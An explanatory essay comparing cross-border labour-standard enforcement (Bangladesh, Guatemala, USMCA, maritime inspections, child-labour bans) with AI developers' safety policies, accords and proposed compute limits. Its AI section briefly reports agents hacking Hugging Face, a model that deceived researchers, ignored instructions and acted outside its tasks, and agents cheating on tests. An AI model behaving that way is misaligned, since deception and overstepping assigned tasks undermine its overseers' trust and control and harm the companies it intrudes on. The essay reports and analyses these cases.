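The best evidence on enforcement by buyers comes from the Alliance. A 2013 change in Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, and many factories ignored it. In *Multinational enforcement of labor law*, Boudreau (2020) randomly assigned 41 of 84 factories that supplied Alliance members to a six-month programme to enforce the law. Those factories complied better and became safer by several measures, without a significant loss of efficiency. In a later article, Boudreau calls the improvement in safety small but statistically significant.

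The gains came from factories that were already well managed. In badly managed ones neither compliance nor safety improved, and workers became less satisfied with their jobs. As with the listed factories in Cambodia, the main obstacle may have been a lack of ability to change rather than a lack of motive. The experiment tested only one rule, in factories that Alliance members were already inspecting for other hazards, so the Alliance as a whole could have had a larger effect than the experiment measured.

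Workers may have paid for part of the improvement. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) compares garment workers with workers in similar industries, using six national surveys from 2003 to 2016. After the collapse, conditions improved and women's wages rose for a time. But by 2016, women's wages were down by 20%, and the share of women with a written contract had dropped by 19 percentage points. Bossavie and colleagues suggest that employers recovered the cost of better conditions, such as sick leave, from women who earned more than the new minimum wage.

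That finding may not have survived revision. *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector?* (Nagashima, 2024) summarizes the version published in 2023 and describes the improvement in wages and conditions as dramatic. In either version, the study measures the combined effect of everything that changed after the disaster, including a higher minimum wage and buyers' growing reluctance to use small subcontractors, so it can't isolate the effect of the Accord.

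The Alliance closed at the end of 2018. Bangladeshi factory owners wanted the Accord's foreign-run inspectorate to leave too, and in 2020 the Accord handed its inspections to a local body, the RMG Sustainability Council. Owners, brands and unions share the council's seats, so the owners have a say over their own inspectors, as the mill-owning magistrates of Stockport did over prosecutions. However, the brands and unions together can outvote them. In 2021 the brands and unions kept the threat of arbitration in a new International Accord, and they have since extended that agreement to Pakistan. In 2023 they renewed it for three years, with provision for three more.

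### The failed case against Guatemala

Governments can use trade agreements to exert power over foreign employers through control of their own markets, but they have seldom done so. In 2008 American and Guatemalan unions complained that Guatemala was breaking its trade agreement with the United States by not enforcing its own labour laws. The American government took up the complaint, which became the first labour dispute under such an agreement to reach an arbitration panel. The panel ruled against the United States in June 2017, nine years after the unions complained.

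The panel accepted that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders protecting 74 workers at eight workplaces. But the agreement prohibited only a "sustained or recurring" failure that occurred "in a manner affecting trade". The panel took "in a manner affecting trade" to mean that the failure had to give an employer some competitive advantage, and it found enough proof of that in only one case, which wasn't a recurring failure.

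So governments had written a clause to stop unfair competition, but it was unusable because nobody could prove that such competition had occurred. An outsider can rarely show how much a company saved by sacking union members, or whether the saving won it any orders. Statistical studies of a race to the bottom face the same difficulty, even with data on more than a hundred countries.

### One factory at a time in Mexico

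The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement took effect in July 2020, and its negotiators had learned from the Guatemalan case. In disputes between governments, a panel now presumes that a failure to enforce labour law affects trade unless the accused government proves otherwise. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026), some members of Congress still doubted that such disputes could secure compliance and wanted a new tool, which led to the rapid-response mechanism. It deals with one workplace at a time.

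The mechanism covers only the right to form unions and bargain collectively. Anyone with an interest can petition the American government, which has 30 days to review the evidence before deciding whether to ask Mexico to investigate. If the governments can't agree on a remedy, a panel can decide whether the employer violated workers' rights. The United States can then withdraw the workplace's low tariffs or impose other penalties, and it can block repeat offenders' goods. It can also delay settling the final customs bill on a plant's goods while the case continues, so the owner faces a possible cost from the start.

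Losing low tariffs is a bigger penalty when the normal tariff is higher. A plant that exports $50 million of goods a year would lose $1.25 million a year if the normal tariff is 2.5%, $12.5 million if it is 25%, and nothing if it is zero. Governments set tariffs for reasons unrelated to labour, so the penalty, F in the earlier formula, can rise or fall without anyone deciding to punish violations differently.

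The United States opened 37 cases at 36 workplaces under the USMCA's Rapid Response Mechanism between July 2020 and June 2025, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins*. It kept using the mechanism after the change of president in 2025. HR Policy Global's *USMCA's Rapid Response Mechanism Hits 38 Cases, 6 under Trump 2.0* (2025) counts 38 cases, six of which began that year under the Trump administration. Employers have rehired dismissed workers with back pay, and workers have voted in fair elections for unions that then won better contracts.

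Most cases ended without a panel. Yazaki promised to stay neutral between unions at its car-parts plant in León and to respect minority unions. In August 2026 the United States announced that the matter was resolved and that it was settling the plant's customs bills again, according to *United States Announces Successful Resolution of Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Matter* (2026) from USTR, the American government's trade office. When the owner of the Camino Rojo mine contested a case, a panel found a "severe" denial of workers' rights in March 2026. This was the second panel ruling for the United States.

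The process is faster than the Guatemalan one, but it can still take more than a year. Wallace (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes a plan for four workplaces that the two governments agreed in February 2026. Unions had filed the first of the petitions in October 2024, about 16 months earlier.

A few dozen cases can't directly change conditions across Mexican industry. Benjamin Davis of the United Steelworkers, an American union, said that the mechanism had helped in some places and probably set an example elsewhere, but had "not actually changed the reality" for Mexican workers as a whole. Its indirect effect could be larger, since a real union can keep bargaining after the American officials have moved on. But the totals don't measure this effect, and researchers would have to compare similar plants with and without cases to do so.

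The mechanism's future is uncertain. The United States and Mexico made it a formal subject of negotiation in late July 2026, while the three countries were reviewing the whole agreement. ICPA's *Labor* (2026) reports that the legal rule was still unchanged in October.

### Ships and the ports they need

Shipping nearly meets both of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conditions for a race between jurisdictions. A shipowner can register a ship in almost any country, and that country's law then governs the crew's pay and hours. Changing a ship's flag is much easier than moving a cotton mill. Countries earn fees from registering foreign ships, so they have a reason to offer lenient rules.

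The Maritime Labour Convention, which the ILO adopted in 2006, sets minimum terms for seafarers' contracts, wages, rest, food and medical care, and gives inspection powers to the countries that ships visit. A country that ratifies the convention must not treat ships from non-ratifying countries more favourably than ships from ratifying ones. The Paris MoU, a group of mainly European maritime authorities, goes further in its *Guidelines on ILO MLC 2006* (2026), which tells inspectors to examine ships from non-ratifying countries in more detail. An owner who registers a ship in such a country to avoid the convention therefore gets more attention from these inspectors.

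Paris MoU members detained 113 ships for breaches of the Maritime Labour Convention in its first year in force, from August 2013, or 17.4% of all the ships they detained, according to Haun (2014), in *Paris MoU Reports 113 MLC Detentions in First Year*. Unpaid wages were the most common serious problem, followed by crews that were too small. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority held one ship until the owner had paid all the wages due and sent home the seafarers whose contracts had run out. It later banned the ship from Australian ports for six months.

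Detention costs shipowners enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose an owner saves $48,000 a year by underpaying each of 20 seafarers by $200 a month, and the ship earns $20,000 a day (all invented figures). Ten days in detention would cost $200,000, so cheating wouldn't pay if the chance of detention were above 24% a year. Having to repay the wages and losing future contracts would lower that threshold. A ship that calls at many ports also gives many inspectors a chance to find the underpayment.

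Breaches are also easier to detect in port than they were under the ban on night work for women, because a ship brings the workplace to the inspectors, along with its crew and wage records. In a campaign on contracts and wages, inspectors checked 3,863 ships and detained only 30, which Paris MoU (2025) considers a good result. But some owners may keep false records, and seafarers may worry that complaining will make it harder to get another job, so the low detention rate doesn't prove that nearly every crew was paid.

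The system worked badly when the ports' interests changed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments closed their borders to foreign crews, and by late 2020 about 400,000 seafarers were stuck on board after their contracts had ended. The convention gave them a right to go home, but the ports that would normally have detained ships for keeping crews too long were preventing those crews from leaving.

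Several countries still hadn't ratified the convention by 2026, and a ship that trades only between them can avoid these inspections. The convention also leaves out fishing vessels. But an ordinary cargo ship would have to give up most of the world's trade to avoid every country that applies the convention, so these inspections are harder to escape than rules a clothing company can avoid by not selling to the United States.

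### Bans that sent more children to work

Enforcing a standard can hurt the people it is meant to protect, and the clearest evidence comes from child labour. India's Child Labour Act of 1986 banned children under 14 from working in certain industries but exempted farms and family workshops. *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation* (Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li, 2020) compared children just under 14 with slightly older ones, before and after the ban. The younger children became more likely to work relative to the older group, and their wages fell relative to adult wages.

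Child labour probably rose because the ban lowered children's wages. Employers who risk a fine for hiring a child will do so only at a lower wage, and children who lose factory jobs compete for work in places the ban doesn't cover. Suppose a family needs 60 rupees a week beyond what the parents earn. At 6 rupees an hour, a child has to work 10 hours. If the ban cuts the child's wage to 5 rupees, the child has to work 12 hours, or a younger sibling has to start. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that school enrolment fell as child labour rose, and that families ate less and owned less after the ban.

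Something similar seems to happen with trade agreements. *Child Labor Standards in Regional Trade Agreements*, by Abman, Lundberg and colleagues, covers 101 developing countries. After agreements without a ban on child labour, fewer children worked and more went to school, presumably because trade raised family incomes. Agreements with a ban led more children aged 14 to 17 to work and reduced school enrolment among both younger and older children. Income gaps between households narrowed, but only because poorer households earned more from their children's work.

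Countries that accept a ban may differ from those that don't in ways the researchers couldn't fully control for. But the two studies agree, and the mechanism depends on poverty and weak enforcement, which many developing countries share. The mechanism also fits the American experience of 1938, when Congress paired the age limit with a minimum wage that raised what many poor parents could earn.

Boycotts and imposed standards could also delay reform in the exporting country by weakening support there for a ban on child labour, according to *International Labor Standards and the Political Economy of Child Labor Regulation*. Adult workers often back such bans because children compete with them for jobs. If foreign buyers push children out of export factories and into family work, the adults lose this reason to campaign, leaving children in the rest of the economy without their support.

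### The charge of protectionism

Governments of exporting countries often suspect that labour clauses are really meant to shield workers and companies in rich countries from cheaper competitors, and they have grounds to. American textile companies had asked for limits on Cambodian clothing before anyone offered a bonus for good conditions, and the bonus only loosened limits that the United States had just imposed. The rapid-response mechanism is also lopsided. The United States can use it against a wide range of Mexican workplaces, but Mexico can use it against an American one only if the employer is already under an enforced order from the American labour board.

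A rule can have selfish supporters and still help workers. Large steam mills may have gained from Britain's Factory Act of 1833, and northern manufacturers from the American minimum wage. A more useful test than the supporters' motives is whether an exporter can get the restriction lifted by meeting the standard at a cost it can bear. A company that wants protection from Mexican car parts gains little if the Mexican plant holds a fair union election and gets its low tariffs back. In Cambodia, the factories had to follow Cambodian rather than American law, and their workforce almost tripled.

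The Maritime Labour Convention passes this test most easily, because a port has to apply the same standard to its own country's ships. But equal treatment isn't enough if the standard is too expensive to meet. A rule that every imported shirt must be made by workers paid at least the American minimum wage would treat all countries alike but shut out most poor ones. The four schemes avoid this by leaving wage levels largely to national law, contracts or bargaining.

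Cambodian manufacturers complained instead that they got too little in return. When the United States offered a 9% bonus for 2002, Van Sou Ieng said in The Cambodia Daily's *US Renews Cambodian Textile Pact With Cambodia* that he had hoped for the larger increases available to WTO members, none of which had given inspectors the same access. Three years later the quotas ended for WTO members in general, including those that had never let an ILO monitor into a factory.

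## Safety standards among AI developers

AI companies began writing their own safety standards in 2023. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI wrote most of its Preparedness Framework in December, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Both documents tie precautions to what a model can do. For example, if tests suggest a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company should strengthen its safeguards before going further. A developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, and both companies have since added clauses about their rivals.

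### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic originally promised that, whatever its rivals did, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Version 3.0 of the policy removed this promise in February 2026. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as its reasons.

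Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. The policy concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means Anthropic loosened its rule because it expected rivals to undercut it.

Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It also makes some promises that depend on competitors. The most important ones concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's own researchers at a competitive cost or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

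| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
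| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row isn't in the policy's list but follows from the other rows, and it describes the situation in which a race is most likely. The promise in the second row resembles France's ratification of the eight-hour convention, which depended on Germany and Britain ratifying too. Anyone could check whether Germany had ratified, but Anthropic needs strong evidence about the safety measures inside every competing company, and it admits in the policy that it will often lack this information.

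In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", by which it presumably meant more protective than the rival's.

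The check on overall risk, which looks like the strictest of these conditions, may weaken just when it matters, after another company has released a dangerous model. A second model that helps people break into computer networks, for example, adds less danger than the first. Each developer could then relax its safeguards and truthfully say that it had made little difference. If they all kept their safeguards slightly stronger than those of the most careless company, safeguards would not disappear, but that company would in effect set everyone's standard. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

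### Models that developers held back

Developers have sometimes slowed down anyway. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The reasons included the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's AI agents, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework.

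According to TechSpot, the announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down. But the two-week pause had already ended when it was announced, so it probably began before the threat. In September, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

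OpenAI's new precautions include monitoring its models, which it estimates takes about 20% more computing power than running them unmonitored. A rival that skipped the monitoring could therefore do about a fifth more work with the same chips. A much smaller cost difference led one American company to give up the safer match. The temptation to skip monitoring is weaker than this comparison suggests, however, because a developer whose agents hack other companies may face lawsuits and lose customers.

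In late September OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays reports that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

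Withholding the model was real restraint, since OpenAI expected it to be a major improvement. But customers don't want an assistant that deceives them, so the company would have had a commercial reason to withhold it even without a safety standard. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test would be a model that obeys its users perfectly and harms other people.

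The Chinese company Moonshot came closer to that test in October. The Next Web reported that, to limit misuse, the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. This made the model worse at hacking, so Moonshot gave up an ability that some customers would probably have paid for. It later published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough computing power can try to teach the model what Moonshot left out.

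### Cheaper models from abroad

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights. According to The Record, a news site, the companies like these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. Foreign developers can therefore take business from American ones, but it doesn't follow that weaker safety standards make their models cheap. Moonshot's model was cheaper than its rivals even though the company had deliberately limited it.

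The chairs recommended barring such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This might protect American networks, but market access would depend on where a model comes from, so the proposal gives Chinese developers no reason to adopt a safety standard. Cambodian factories could earn more access to the American market by treating workers better, whereas Moonshot couldn't escape the ban by making its models safer.

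Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach the current frontier. If he is right, an agreement among the leading American companies would cover a shrinking share of dangerous models. He also argues that most open models compete on cost and control rather than on being the most capable. If so, rules for the most capable models could exempt most open ones.

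### An accord without penalties

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should test the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board should oversee the whole system.

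The accord creates no legal duties, and no Chinese developer signed it. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start". The accord provides for auditors but no fines, the reverse of Britain's early factory laws, which had fines but no inspectors. In the earlier formula, auditors may raise the chance of detection, p, but the penalty, F, is still little more than embarrassment.

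The accord fits the administration's general approach. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump said in November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.

In September Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which hasn't become law. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw AI far more capable than people and systems that show listed warning signs, and it would pause advanced development. Like the American child labour law of 1916, it would bind every domestic company, but it couldn't by itself stop foreign companies from developing banned systems abroad.

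### State and European laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed or considered laws on the most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, several recent state laws require companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices. Such laws make it harder for a company to weaken its standards quietly, but they let companies largely decide how strict to be. The maximum penalty under California's law, SB 53, is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the $30 billion or more that OpenAI was reportedly seeking from investors in September.

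OpenAI supports these laws and has asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including shared standards on when development should slow or stop. That month it also endorsed four more California bills, including some it said it hadn't previously supported. Like the Staffordshire pottery firms, it wants a law that binds its competitors as well as itself. This is better evidence of competitive pressure than a request for exemption would be, although a large company may also favour a rule that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Lehane says the rules should apply only to a handful of well-funded laboratories, which partly addresses this concern.

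A national law could still weaken standards if it prevented states from setting stricter ones. Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this passage with approval. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a floor of this kind and let states adopt stricter standards.

The European Union's AI Act has heavier penalties, with fines for developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its original timetable let the European Commission start imposing these fines in August 2026. A company with annual sales of $50 billion, for example, could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. The Act covers foreign companies that sell in Europe, so a developer can't avoid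 it by moving its laboratory elsewhere.

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months in most cases. Its main specific reason was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready, but it presented the wider package as a way to make European business more competitive.

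Governments and companies don't always give competition as their reason for loosening a standard. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring one level of its security measures to protect against theft by skilled insiders. It said the dangers this level addressed didn't depend much on such thefts. But competition was an explicit reason for removing the pause, and OpenAI's clause is entirely about rivals. In both of these cases, the company was worried about a rival that wasn't bound by a common rule.

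### Looking inside a laboratory

An inspector can't tell how carefully a company trained a model just by using it. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

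Access to private material changed the verdict, so anyone who read only the public report would have been too reassured. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting a critic see the material. But METR could only publish its opinion, and the developers that most need inspection are probably the least likely to invite it.

Amodei wants to go further and place outside evaluators inside every leading developer, with access like that of employees. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company lists three things the evaluators could track:

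- how much of its research AI performs
- how well people oversee its AI agents
- how it divides up its computing power

Amodei also thinks competition can raise standards, which he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then usually become more interested in those practices. This resembles the pressure that Nike and other brands put on Cambodian factories. It works only for practices that recruits or customers can see and care about. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to develop capabilities faster, and that even its own standards are far too low.

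Outsiders can compare some of the behaviour of AI agents without the developers' permission. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 test scenarios. Publishing these results may push developers to improve, as publication seems to have done with some Cambodian factories, but it may also encourage developers to train their agents for the published test.

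### Measuring how fast AI is advancing

Some proposals would limit how capable models become until safety research catches up. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a plan from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Each laboratory would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss and promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

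Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it does this. If the model gave the correct next pieces of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model has a perplexity of 10 if it gives each correct piece of text a probability of one in ten, and 8 if the probability is one in eight. A limit might bar any laboratory from going below 8 until it has passed a particular test of its monitoring.

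A numerical limit is easier to check than a promise to be careful. But Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains a model to write code or solve science problems. A company could stop at the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make its model more capable. Perplexity also depends on the text, so inspectors would need to test every company's models on the same text and make sure that no company had trained on it. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but says that a complete system would have to address its drawbacks as a basis for limits.

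Counting computing power is another option, since large computing centres are hard to hide. It became less promising in December, when Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it had released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried that computing centres too small for a treaty to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered most of its models, so the largest could have used more. California's SB 53 law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and a legal threshold like this can miss capable models as training becomes more efficient.

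*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes checking what a company uses its chips for. The company would log every job on its computers, including the type of work, the model and the chip-hours. Auditors would then calculate the share of computing that went into making models more capable. In one of the paper's examples, this share is 66% without a slowdown and 20% with one, when another 51% goes to serving customers. A company could keep selling its existing models, so a slowdown would cost it less.

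British factory inspectors failed at a similar task when mill owners staggered shifts. Dean and Larsen admit their basic method isn't robust enough if companies have strong reasons to cheat, for example by labelling research as customer service. They think extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. If this means six percentage points, a company that reported using its full allowance of 20% might be using 26%, which is 30% more than allowed.

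### Chips, cloud services and markets

Leading developers need advanced chips, cloud computing and paying customers, so a government could make access to any of these conditional on safety. Nvidia, whose chips many developers depend on, signed the accord. But signatories are asked to control their own models, and Mascellino's account includes no promise to withhold chips from companies that refuse.

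The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three further bills on chips and export controls, called Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Amodei also wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping the controls. Such controls can slow Chinese developers down, which gives American developers more time to be careful. But they reward a Chinese developer for meeting a safety standard only if the United States offers to relax them in return, which Amodei would not do. The two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

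A cloud company can cut off a developer that rents its computers, but some of the largest developers own their data centres, and several cloud companies compete for the rest. A cloud company that imposed a safety rule alone could lose customers to its competitors, just as a match manufacturer acting alone could. Sales are probably the best point of control for commercial models, and the European law relies on them. Controlling sales does little to restrain a developer that gives its weights away, because people can download and copy the weights without buying anything.

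### Honesty, privacy and human decisions

Most of these standards aim to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic's policy covers dangers such as weapons and sabotage by AI, and says that other documents deal with the company's other concerns. The accord's list includes cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. A company could keep every promise in both documents and still sell AI that erodes privacy or gradually takes decisions away from people.

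Developers' voluntary standards for wider values have been fragile. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it stopped treating mass manipulation as one of the critical risks, according to Fortune (2025). In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets California's law and the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. The new framework covers harmful manipulation alongside weapons and loss of control. It states that the older document still describes the company's own approach, including where that approach goes beyond the law. For manipulation, the law seems to have required more than the company's own standard did.

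Other laws protect particular values. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to face important decisions made by a machine alone. The AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, which the Commission proposed to postpone, require human oversight. SB 1119, one of the California bills that OpenAI endorsed, would require parental controls and independent audits for chatbots that act as companions to children. The ILO's new convention on platform work also calls for human oversight of the software that manages workers.

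These rules mostly protect the customer, child or worker whom an AI system deals with directly. They do much less to limit how far a company or government may hand its own decisions to AI. The closest proposal is Amodei's speed limit, which would prevent AI from completely taking over the development of its successors, but it concerns AI research and Congress hasn't adopted it. The directors in Critch's story, who keep cutting the meetings in which their AI checks what they want, probably wouldn't break any of these rules.
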